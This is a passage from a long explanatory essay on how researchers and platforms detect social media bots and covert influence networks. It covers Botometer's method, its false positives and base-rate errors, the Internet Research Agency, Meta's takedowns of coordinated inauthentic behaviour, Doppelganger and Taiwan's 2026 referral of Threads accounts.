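In early 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a four-week contest to find bots on Twitter. The data came from an earlier experiment in which teams had run bots among anti-vaccine activists, so the organisers knew which accounts were automated. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes how six teams searched 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets for the bots that promoted vaccination. The teams did not know that there were 39. They gained a point for each bot they found, lost a quarter of a point for each wrong guess, and gained a point for each day left in the contest once they had found them all.

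| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana and Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

These are very good results for a population in which only 0.55% of accounts were targets, but no team got them by scoring accounts automatically. Sentimetrix, a company, found its first four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts by hand. Typical clues were stock photographs and mismatches, such as a picture of a bearded older man on an account called MaryJones17. The company then found 25 more by looking for accounts that resembled or were connected to those four. This finally gave it enough examples to train a classifier, which picked out the last ten. None of the teams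 found the existing friendship-based Sybil detectors useful.

A server told the teams immediately whether each guess was right, an important advantage that real investigators don't have. Subrahmanian and colleagues concluded that machine learning was not enough by itself and that people had to be involved throughout. Most researchers who later used Botometer left out this human involvement.

### How Botometer scored an account

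Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, set out the method in detail. They started with labelled examples, about 15,000 bots from the Texas A&M honeypots and 16,000 human accounts. For each account, the program collected up to 200 of its latest tweets and up to 100 tweets by others that mentioned it. It then reduced all this to 1,150 numbers, or "features", of six kinds:

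- **Profile:** the age of the account, the digits in its name, its number of followers, and whether it still had the default picture.
- **Contacts:** the languages, ages and popularity of the accounts that it retweeted or mentioned, and of those that retweeted or mentioned it.
- **Network:** the shape of the links formed by retweets, mentions and hashtags used together.
- **Timing:** the rate of posting and the gaps between tweets.
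- **Language:** the length of tweets, the variety of words, and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.
- **Sentiment:** how happy, agitated or extreme the wording was.

A "random forest" of 100 decision trees turned the features into a score. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account posts more than 50 times a day and, if so, whether it is less than three months old. The answers determine whether the tree classifies the account as a bot or a human. The trees learn from different random selections of the examples and features, so they tend to make different mistakes, and a vote among them is more reliable than any one tree. If 62 of the 100 trees vote "bot", the score is 0.62.

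Many users took such a score to mean a 62% chance that the account was a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, a chapter by Botometer's developers, explain that it shows only how the trees voted. The developers changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5, and in version 3 they added a separate figure, the "complete automation probability". They calculated it with Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

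Here P(bot) is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots. Suppose that 20% of bots and 5% of humans receive a certain score. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80% chance of being a bot. If 15% are bots, as Botometer assumed, the chance is 41%, and if 1% are, it is 4%.

Version 4, released in 2020, replaced the single forest with several, one for recognising humans and one for each type of bot. The forest with the clearest result determined the score. The developers had noticed that human accounts tend to resemble one another, while bots differ by purpose. Fake followers, for example, stand out because they follow far more accounts than follow them. The new design worked better on accounts unlike those in the training data, though the developers acknowledged that such accounts remained a problem.

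### Where "9 to 15%" came from

Varol and colleagues also used the tool to estimate how common bots were. They monitored about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept the accounts that used English and had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months. These criteria left about 14 million accounts and excluded people who mainly read Twitter.

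The honeypot bots were several years old by then, so the researchers collected newer examples. They took 300 accounts from each tenth of the score range, and four volunteers helped label these 3,000 as human, bot or undecided. The labellers had seen examples but had no precise rules. When two people labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the original model scored 0.95 on the honeypot data but 0.85 on the new accounts. It gave most honeypot bots bot scores near 0.9, while the newer bots clustered around 0.6, much closer to people's scores.

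Varol and colleagues chose the cut-off score that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, and counted every account above it as a bot. With a model trained only on honeypot data, 9% of the 14 million accounts scored above the cut-off. With one trained only on the newly labelled accounts, up to 15% did. The range shows how much the estimate depended on the training examples, and is not a margin of error. The researchers thought even 15% might be too low, because sophisticated bots could have fooled the labellers.

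The estimate could also have been too high. After adjusting for the mix of scores among the 14 million accounts, the researchers found that the original model disagreed with the human labels on 14% of accounts, about as large as the share of bots they were trying to measure. Some of these errors would have cancelled out, since wrongly flagged people raise the count and missed bots lower it, but nobody knew whether they balanced.

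### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

When fake accounts are rare, a detection method can flag more real users than fakes, which also distorts estimates of how many fakes there are. Suppose a method catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags only 5% of real users, which is better than Botometer did on the labelled accounts. If it is run on 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are fake, it correctly flags 45,000 of the 50,000 fakes but also flags 47,500 of the 950,000 real users. More than half of the flagged accounts are therefore real, and counting the flags would put the share of fakes at 9.25% instead of 5%.

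| True share of fakes | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Share of accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% | 17.8% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 50,000 | 0% | 5.0% |

A researcher who simply counts flags will report about 6% when the truth is 1%, and 5% when there are no fakes at all. In principle there is a remedy:

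true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With 9.25% flagged, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5%, which is correct. But if the method actually flags 7% of real users in this discussion, only 2.7% of the accounts are fake. The remedy works only if the researcher knows the error rate for the people under study, and Botometer's critics showed that this rate varied widely.

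### Politicians, doctors and a sick dog

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bot accounts openly identified as bots. They also used the accounts that Varol's team had labelled. From March to June 2019 they requested Botometer scores every day and obtained usable results for 4,134 accounts.

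The study weighted its sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, following Varol's upper estimate, and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76 from earlier research. Precision was 59% and recall 20%, so about four in ten flagged accounts belonged to humans and four in five bots went undetected. When the human accounts were those of German politicians, precision fell to 24% and recall to 10%.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the mostly English-language bots were above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 7.4% of the German politicians but only 0.6% of the American ones. A researcher who repeated a study a week later could have got a different list of bots.

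Botometer may have done well on American politicians because their accounts were in its training data. It gave 47% of Congress members on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022). Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the developers had added these accounts as examples of humans. In May 2019, Botometer still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa. It also missed 61% of the bots in one public collection.

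Gallwitz and Kreil then repeated an earlier published study, which had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. Using the same cut-off of 0.76 in 2019, they got 51.8%, or 270,572 accounts. They inspected 109 of these, spread evenly down the ranked list, and found no bots. More than a fifth had only ever posted one tweet, which was enough to give them a very high score. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account.

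For a second test, they obtained the list of 197,971 "bots" from a study of tweets about vaccines. They checked 121 and found that 116 showed no sign of automation. The 116 included a paediatrician in California, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had shared an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, which mentioned vaccinations. The five automated accounts included a Dutch feed of research jobs, and none spread criticism of vaccines.

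This is strong evidence against the two bot counts, but Gallwitz and Kreil went further and wrote that the best estimate of bots among the German parties' followers was zero. Their sample of 109 accounts was too small to establish that. If 2% of the flagged accounts, or about 5,400, had been bots, a sample of that size would still have missed them all about one time in nine. They also judged accounts by their public behaviour, and a carefully run fake may look genuine. Finally, they did not examine the accounts that Botometer had rated as human.

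Their argument about cut-offs doesn't depend on the samples. A researcher can get almost any estimate of the share of bots by moving the cut-off, and choosing the right cut-off requires knowing roughly how many bots there are, which is what the researcher set out to measure. Botometer's assumed base rate of 15% had the same weakness, because it came from an earlier version of Botometer.

### The developers' reply

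Botometer's developers agreed with part of this criticism. Their website had warned users against picking an arbitrary cut-off and calling everything above it a bot. In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, and in the later chapter, they explained how to use the tool more carefully. Yang, Varol and colleagues advise researchers to compare the whole spread of scores in two groups, such as the accounts discussing a topic and a baseline group, and, if they must divide accounts into bots and humans, to repeat the analysis with several cut-offs to see whether the findings hold.

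Comparing the spread of scores in different groups avoids the need for a cut-off, but it doesn't remove the errors in the scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already considered and rejected the idea because groups made up entirely of humans had visibly different spreads. German politicians could look more "automated" than American ones when neither group contained any bots. The developers suggested that some of the German accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above their cut-off and found only one whose account was partly automated. She had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter as well. Most of the others had been inactive.

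The developers recommend that researchers who need high accuracy label a batch of accounts from the discussion they are studying and train a classifier on those. This is sound advice, and the labels would also provide the error rate for that discussion, which the correction formula needs. But having to label accounts removes much of Botometer's appeal, since researchers used it to avoid doing that themselves.

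### Musk, Twitter and the 5% figure

In 2022, the difficulty of counting bots became an issue in a dispute over the sale of Twitter. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion, then put the deal on hold and demanded proof of its claim that fewer than 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. Twitter sued to enforce the deal. Musk's side countersued, using Botometer to estimate that about a third of "visible accounts" were false or spam.

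The two sides were measuring shares of different populations. Twitter's 5% referred to "monetizable daily active users", the people it could show advertisements to on a given day. According to CPO Magazine, the company used an undisclosed method to count them and left out accounts it knew to be automated. The count could include someone who read Twitter every day but never posted. Botometer can't score an account that has never tweeted, so an analysis based on it leaves such people out but may include automated accounts that Twitter had excluded.

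Both figures could have been right. Suppose there were 300 million visible accounts, and Twitter counted 200 million of them as users who could see advertisements. If 8 million of those 200 million were spam, Twitter's figure would be 4%. If 82 million of the other 100 million were also automated or fake, the share among all visible accounts would be 30%.

The sides also differed in what they counted and how. Two of Botometer's developers pointed out in Nieman Lab (2022) that people used "fake accounts", "spam accounts" and "bots" interchangeably, though a person who sends spam by hand isn't a bot. Twitter's reviewers judged samples of accounts using private data. Musk's team said in its countersuit, quoted in SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims*, that limited data and time had constrained its analysis. A Botometer count would also have depended on the cut-off the team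 chose.

Filippo Menczer, who led the Indiana group and had advised Twitter earlier that year, told CBS News in *As Twitter's new owner, Musk gets his chance to defeat bots* that precise counts were "almost impossible". He guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed". Musk completed the purchase in October, so no court decided between the figures.

### After Botometer lost its data

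Under Musk, Twitter ended free access to the data that Botometer needed to score accounts. Studies have continued to use Botometer scores, and their methods vary as much as before. *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025) treats every account above 0.5 as a bot and removes it. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of people who share false news, reviewed all 272 accounts above 0.4 and excluded none, citing the risk of false positives.

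*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) follows the developers' advice more closely. It calculates its averages for bots and humans at every cut-off from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. This shows whether a result depends on the cut-off, but it can't correct for accounts that have no score. Of 96,836 accounts that had supported cancer misinformation, a third had no score, mostly because the platform had suspended them or they no longer existed. If bots were more likely than people to disappear, the scored accounts under-represent bots.

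Some researchers now look at how an account changes over time. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, because operators often give old accounts new purposes or alter their habits to avoid detection. Their method records an account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a tweet, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. A second string records what the posts contained, such as text, links or pictures. The method then cuts each string into segments and measures how much the segments differ.

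One of its measures uses file compression, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. If C(*s*) is the compressed length of a segment *s*, the distance between two segments is

[C(*s*₁*s*₂) − the smaller of C(*s*₁) and C(*s*₂)] / the larger of C(*s*₁) and C(*s*₂)

where *s*₁*s*₂ is the two segments joined together. Suppose each segment takes up 40 bytes when compressed. If the second repeats the habits of the first, the joined string may need only 44 bytes, and the distance is 4/40, or 0.1. If they have little in common it may need 76, for a distance of 0.9. The program sorts an account's distances into ten ranges for actions and ten for content. It then compares these 20 numbers with those of labelled accounts and gives the new account the label of its nearest matches.

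Human accounts in the study mostly changed a little from one segment to the next. Some bots barely changed, while others changed abruptly. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested the method on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans. Using behaviour change alone, it achieved an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The fourth version of Botometer, an older tool that uses more than 1,000 features, scored 0.92.

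The new method did better on accounts from 32 covert influence campaigns, which the researchers mixed with equal numbers of ordinary accounts. Its average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the best of three methods that look for shared retweets, shared hashtags or similar posting times. On fox8, a network of bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, the new method scored 0.94, but two of the other three scored 0.99.

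If the method missed fake accounts and wrongly flagged ordinary ones at the same rate in the campaign test, that rate was about 12%. At that rate, only about 7% of its flags would be correct where 1% of accounts are fake. The method was also trained on labelled accounts from the same campaigns, which an investigator facing an unknown campaign would not have. All the data came from before Twitter became X.

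The tests also showed that fake accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, though the pattern differed from campaign to campaign.

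## Troll farms and the investigation of whole networks, 2016 to 2026

Botometer looked for signs of software, but the operation that did most to change platforms' policies depended on office workers. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), the kind of organisation people call a troll farm, registered as a company in 2013 and worked from 55 Savushkina Street in St Petersburg. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018) alleged that it had departments for graphics, data analysis, computing and finance. Companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts, funded it. By September 2016 the monthly budget for the wider programme, which also covered Russia and other countries, exceeded $1.25 million.

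### Inside the Internet Research Agency

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019, collects former employees' descriptions of the work. In 2015 about 400 people worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms, while managers watched them on CCTV and tracked statistics such as clicks and page views. Each shift, one employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. The non-political posts, about baking cakes or favourite songs, made an invented person seem real.

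The team that targeted Americans had more than 80 members by July 2016. Prosecutors alleged that its day and night shifts followed American time zones and that managers handed out lists of American holidays. Managers also checked whether posts sounded American and decided which accounts would publish material and which would promote it. Some accounts became popular, including one that posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 100,000 followers on Twitter.

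The IRA favoured Donald Trump in the 2016 election, but it also worked on both sides of American disputes. Its Facebook groups included "Blacktivist" and the anti-immigration "Secured Borders". On about 12 November 2016, just after Trump won, staff used one group to organise a rally supporting him in New York and another to organise a rally against him there.

A bot score could give little warning of such accounts. Botometer's measures of timing and language look fairly normal when people write the posts. The IRA also penalised staff who copied old posts instead of writing new ones. Leaked documents from 2014 set a target of 50 tweets a day for someone running ten Twitter accounts, or about five per account if that was the total. A low bot score would have been correct, since a person did write the posts, but it could not reveal that the person was a Russian employee posing as an American.

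According to WGBH (2017), Twitter told the Senate in October 2017 that it had found 2,752 accounts linked to Russia and, in a separate count, more than 36,000 automated accounts.

The connections between the IRA's accounts could expose the operation. Because of Savchuk's quota, accounts that looked ordinary individually were constantly commenting on one another. The accounts also shared equipment, because the IRA rented servers in the United States to hide its location and registered hundreds of email addresses under false names.

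### How many accounts and how many people

Facebook first counted about 470 fake accounts and Pages, according to Quartz's *Four frightening facts Facebook disclosed at the Congressional hearing today*. They had bought some 3,000 advertisements for about $100,000. Their unpaid posts reached many more people than the advertisements did. According to Facebook figures reported by Fortune (2017), about 80,000 posts first reached 29 million people, some of whom shared them. Facebook also deleted about 170 Instagram accounts, which had posted around 120,000 items.

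According to The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half of U.S. users*, Facebook estimated that 126 million people "may have been served" at least one IRA post between June 2015 and August 2017. This is the best-known figure, but it counts people whether or not they read or noticed a post. Facebook said the posts were a tiny fraction of content on the site. Some reports, including Quartz's, wrongly applied the 126 million figure to the advertisements, which Facebook said had reached about 10 million people. These numbers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

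The Senate committee later counted 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. It relied largely on the companies to identify the Russian accounts, and acknowledged that nobody knew the full extent of the activity. After the election, the IRA's activity had risen 238% on Instagram and 59% on Facebook. Journalists had described its methods in 2014 and 2015, but the accounts the committee studied stayed online until autumn 2017.

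### From information operations to coordinated inauthentic behaviour

In April 2017, Facebook's security team published a paper on what it called information operations, or organised attempts to distort political opinion. The team had already noticed that people, not software, ran most of the fake accounts in such campaigns. But it judged that the activity it knew of during the American election had been very small compared with ordinary political discussion, and it did not name Russia. In September 2017, the company announced that it had found the IRA's advertisements. A list of takedowns kept by Facebook's parent company, Meta (2024), begins with that announcement.

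In April 2018 Facebook also removed IRA Pages and accounts aimed mostly at Russian speakers. It removed them because the IRA controlled them, regardless of what they had posted. This network had spent about $167,000 on advertisements, more than the network aimed at Americans, according to the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an anonymous tally of the company's takedown reports.

Facebook began to use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB) for such cases in 2018. That December its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, described it as groups of people or Pages working together to mislead others about "who they are or what they are doing". In October 2019 the company created a separate category for campaigns by foreign actors or governments and promised to apply its broadest penalties to them. By 2020 it was describing CIB as a coordinated effort, centred on fake accounts,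 to manipulate public debate. Meta's August 2026 wording refers to networks "working together to mislead people using false identities".

The main change is that the policy no longer covers people who hide only their purpose. Read literally, the 2018 wording might have covered the teenagers' prank at Trump's Tulsa rally, but the present wording does not.

Through all these versions, Facebook has said that it judges behaviour, not content. A network breaks the policy if its operators coordinate and use false identities to deceive people about themselves, even if every post is true. The policy applies equally to foreign and domestic operators. Investigators therefore don't have to decide whether a political claim is accurate, and the company can give the same reason for removing accounts on opposite sides of a dispute. A rule against false content would also not have covered much of the IRA's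 work, since opinions about policing and posts about cakes are not false. The drawback is that a politician who spreads a lie under their own name does not violate the policy.

Deceptive campaigns are still hard to distinguish from organised supporters. In October 2020 Facebook banned Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that had worked for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Some of the accounts in its network used slight variations on the real names of the people who ran them, and did little except comment on other people's posts. These people may have believed what they wrote, but some of them used extra accounts to pose as several people. If each had used one account in their own name, the CIB policy would not have applied, even if someone was secretly paying them.

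In 2021, Facebook removed accounts in Germany linked to Querdenken, a movement against Covid restrictions. Most of the accounts belonged to real people, so the company relied on a new policy against groups that organise to break its other rules repeatedly. Those rules include bans on hate speech and harmful health claims, so the policy depended partly on content. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) warn in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* that enforcement in this area can silence activists and that platforms are not open about how they do it. Meta's false-identity test gives real activists some protection, but outsiders usually cannot check whether the company applied it correctly.

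### From a lead to a takedown

An investigation starts with a lead, such as an alert from an automated system, a newspaper article, a tip from the police or another company, or evidence left over from an earlier case. In 2019, for example, a tip from the security firm FireEye led Facebook to an Iranian network. Meta's March 2026 report describes a later Iranian operation that had run dozens of fake American personas on X since 2024 before expanding to Meta's services. Meta credits its automated systems and an internal investigation with finding it there.

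Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, says that the company often failed to follow up leads. In 2018 she found that an administrator of the official Page of Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, was also running hundreds of Pages with the names and photographs of invented people. Facebook limited how many accounts a person could have but let one person run many Pages, which could like and comment much as a user could. Zhang told the Guardian in 2021 that more than three-quarters of those who liked the president's posts during one six-week period were not real people. Facebook removed the network about 11 months after she reported it, and took about 14 months to remove a similar network she reported that harassed the opposition in Azerbaijan.

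Facebook replied that it disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities and had by then removed more than 100 networks, many of them domestic. It also said it had to deal with the most urgent cases first. The delays are well established, since Facebook's own announcements give the dates of removal, but the reasons for them are harder to know. Zhang blamed a lack of staff and a lack of interest in countries that got little American press coverage. She also said that Facebook had held back from removing one Indian network after learning that a member of parliament from the ruling party was involved. Facebook denied that politics had influenced its decision.

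Once investigators have a few suspicious accounts, they look for others connected to them. The operators of one Iranian network used clean devices and proxy servers, which pass on a user's traffic so that it appears to come from elsewhere. Meta found the rest of the network by combining traces of shared infrastructure with similarities in behaviour. A small group of "creator" accounts, including those of an invented American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, produced original posts, and a larger ring of simpler amplifier accounts promoted those posts.

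Each connection investigators follow can also bring in innocent people. Suppose they begin with six accounts and find 14 more on the same two phones. All 20 used a proxy server that 3,000 other accounts used in the same week. Sharing a busy proxy is weak evidence, so the investigators check which of the 3,000 also commented on the network's main Page. If 1% of ordinary users would do so by chance, the investigators will still pick up about 30 innocent accounts. If they also require that an account was registered in the same hour as one of the 20, and 1% of ordinary users would meet that test too, they can expect fewer than one innocent match.

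This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, but political clues often are not. Two supporters of the same party may comment on the same Page, share the same articles and be active during the same debate, so several such matches can be little stronger as evidence than one. Supporters have far less reason to share a phone or register accounts in the same hour.

Meta doesn't publish the tests that a CIB case has to pass or the share of removed accounts that turn out to be genuine. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. At 0.1%, Meta would make 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. Because the figure is a share of everything posted rather than of what Meta removed, it doesn't give the precision of the removals. It also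 covers only pieces of content, so it can't be used to judge the removal of account networks.

The next step is attribution, which Meta words cautiously. It linked the creators and amplifiers to individuals in Iran but did not say that those individuals worked for the Iranian government. It traced another network to freelancers in France and Spain who were probably working for Russians. A network in Israel appeared to serve several paying clients, whom Meta did not name.

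Meta then removes the whole network at once, because removing accounts one by one would show the operators which ones the investigators had found and give them time to hide the others. The American indictment quotes an IRA employee who wrote to a relative, a week after Facebook's announcement in September 2017, that the FBI had "busted our activity" and that she and her colleagues had been busy "covering tracks". Investigators therefore need to save their evidence before the operators learn of the case.

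In the Iranian case, Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. It says it acted before the operation built a genuine audience, though about 41,000 accounts followed the ones on Instagram. Meta did not say how many of those followers were real, so outsiders can't judge the claim.

Meta also shares what it learns, because operators usually use more than one service. After Meta told OpenAI about a Russian network that was using AI models, OpenAI investigated the network itself and removed the operators from its services. Vetted researchers can study posts from removed networks in an archive.

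The investigators' last task is to watch for the operators to return. The IRA returned through a supposed charity whose local staff in Ghana and Nigeria posted about race in America. Investigators looking only for logins from St Petersburg would have missed this network, which Facebook removed in March 2020.

### Dividing an operation into stages

In 2023 Ben Nimmo and Eric Hutchins, who both worked at Meta, published a model of the stages that online operations go through. They called it a "kill chain", a military term that computer security specialists had already borrowed for the steps in a hacking attack. The idea is that defenders who break one link can stop the later ones. The IRA's work provides examples of most stages:

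| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Registering hundreds of email accounts and renting American servers |
| Disguising assets | Inventing American identities |
| Gathering information | Sending two employees on a tour of American states in June 2014 |
| Coordinating and planning | Giving staff a daily list of topics and the conclusions to reach |
| Testing defences | Trying out different posts to see which a platform blocks (a general example) |
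| Evading detection | Teaching staff how to comment on each website without being blocked |
| Indiscriminate engagement | Posting for whoever happens to see it |
| Targeted engagement | Writing to Trump campaign volunteers about rallies |
| Compromising assets | Hacking and publishing private material (Russian military intelligence did this in a separate operation) |
| Enabling longevity | Deleting email accounts after press reports |

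An operation can skip stages or go through them in a different order. The model also covers fraud and spying, so teams working on different threats can compare cases in the same terms.

The model's main practical use is to show where defenders could have acted sooner. A platform that concentrates on posts notices an operation only at the engagement stages, when people may already have seen its content. Catching the operation while it is acquiring or disguising accounts prevents that exposure, but leaves less behaviour to use as evidence. Defenders can't use the model to decide how much evidence is enough, and the number of stages an operation completes is not a measure of its influence.

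### Whose networks Meta removes

By August 2026, Meta had removed hundreds of networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior. They came from 81 countries and had targeted at least 135. Russia was the largest source with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France.

These totals cover only the networks that Meta found, and they count a network of twenty accounts the same as one of several thousand. They also depend on how investigators divide related activity into networks. The anonymous dashboard, which stops at the end of 2025, lists 36 operations from Russia, 24 from Iran and 15 from China. Its figure for China is higher than Meta's later total, so the two totals must be based on different ways of counting some cases. Outsourcing also makes the country of origin harder to interpret, because a firm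 in one country may be working for a client in another.

The biggest advertiser on the dashboard was CLS Strategies, a public relations firm in Washington, which spent about $3.6 million on advertisements aimed at Venezuela, Mexico and Bolivia. Other large spenders included agencies working on Ukrainian elections and a network tied to the Bolivian government. Advertising is only part of an operator's costs, and the IRA spent far more on staff.

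Critics suspect that American companies are harder on their country's rivals than on its allies or its own government. In 2022 Twitter and Meta both removed accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia under false identities. Meta removed 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, and said it had found links to people associated with the US military. In December 2020 it had also removed a network with links to the French military. That network's fake accounts had argued with Russian ones in the Central African Republic, and each side had accused the other of being fake.

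These cases show that the policy also applies to Western governments, but not that platforms treat all governments equally. Reuters reported in 2024 that Facebook had identified fake American military accounts by the summer of 2020 and complained to the Pentagon. Officials asked Facebook to leave them up because many served counter-terrorism purposes, and some remained active. There is no sign that Facebook gave Russian or Iranian operators a similar private warning. The Intercept reported in 2022 that Twitter had given special privileges to some openly military accounts in 2017 at the military's request, and had left them up for years after the military hid its link to them. The companies may have had security reasons for caution, but they delayed action against the American accounts in a way they did not for other operators.

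### Doppelganger and whether takedowns last

Meta removed one of its largest Russian networks in September 2022. The operators had copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Guardian*, filled the copies with false articles and used more than 1,600 Facebook accounts and 700 Pages to spread them. Researchers named the campaign Doppelganger. Meta later attributed it to two Russian companies, including the Social Design Agency.

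The campaign survived, and according to Meta's August 2026 report, by late 2024 it was producing large numbers of crude advertisements, each with a few words over a picture and no link to any website. The advertisements targeted mainly Germany, France and Israel, and Meta says it usually blocked them before anyone saw them. They stopped suddenly in late January 2026, then reappeared in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

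Meanwhile, organisations behind Doppelganger started smaller campaigns of a different kind. Meta attributed some to the Social Design Agency and others to Dialog, a state-linked organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. The report gives sizes for three of them:

| Campaign | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Followers of Pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
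| Social Design Agency: invented news brands for the EU and Ukraine | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1,300 | Not given |
| Dialog: support for a party in Armenia's June 2026 election | 25 | 13 | 13 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Dialog and a public relations firm: Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 69 | 58 | 14 | 8,000 | 900 |

The campaigns in the table had 104 Facebook accounts between them, about a fifteenth of the number in the 2022 network, but they put more work into each account. The Armenian campaign created characters such as Ani, a 25-year-old who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The campaign in Moldova ran opinion polls with leading questions through an invented research institute, then advertised the results as if they were reliable.

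Meta concludes from this and other cases that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Four years of removals did not stop Doppelganger's operators, but Meta argues that the removals made their work worse and reduced its reach. The loss of links supports this, since a picture with a slogan can't lead a reader to a false article. But Meta is assessing its own defences, and other explanations are possible. The new campaigns in Hungary and Armenia coincided with elections, so the operators may have had new instructions. Meta did not explain the pause in January. Small campaigns with carefully made characters may also be harder to find than thousands of crude advertisements, in which case Meta would have missed a larger share of them.

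### Taiwan's referral in November 2026

Before Taiwan's local elections on 28 November 2026, the government and Meta disagreed about how to describe a set of accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based service. Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report. They suspected a Chinese campaign to discourage voting and turn people against one another. Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. A government report sorted 2,400 of them into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, which suggested that someone had created them in batches.

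Meta removed the accounts and said that its systems had already disabled many of them. It called them "low-quality fake accounts" and said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. One Taiwanese official, by contrast, described accounts that first posted about everyday subjects such as fortune-telling, then attacked candidates and finally announced that they would not vote. Officials also reported some 260 accounts to Meta that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions.

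The official and Meta may have been talking about different accounts, since Meta's statement was about the accounts it had removed and Reuters did not say whether these included the video accounts. Most of the flagged accounts may also have still been waiting to be used. The CIB policy allows Meta to remove fake accounts before they are used, because the policy doesn't depend on what they post.

The evidence that the accounts were created in batches is stronger than the evidence about who was responsible. About 74% of the 2,400 accounts gave China as their location, 1% gave Russia and the rest gave none. An operator trying to pass for Taiwanese voters would have had good reason to hide a location in China, though a careless one might not have bothered. The government report concluded only that the operators were in "China or Russia".

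## Mapping coordination from public posts, 2018 to 2026

Taiwanese officials judged the Threads accounts largely by public information, such as their names and posts. Academic researchers usually have to rely on the same kind of information. Until 2018, they also had few examples of accounts that a platform had linked to a covert campaign, so they could rarely check whether a detection method worked.

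On 17 October 2018, Twitter published the posts of 3,841 accounts that it linked to the IRA and 770 that it thought might come from Iran. The archive held more than 10 million tweets and over 2 million images and videos. According to Twitter's *Retrospective Review*, the archive covered every potential information operation the company had found by then. Journalists had already reported on many of the accounts, but the full record of posts let outsiders study how the operations worked. *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) reports an early finding by DFRLab that the IRA had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially during the fighting in Ukraine in late 2014 and early 2015.

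Twitter kept adding to the archive. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Luceri, Pantè and colleagues count more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, which include every tweet each account had posted since its creation.

### What Twitter's labels can prove

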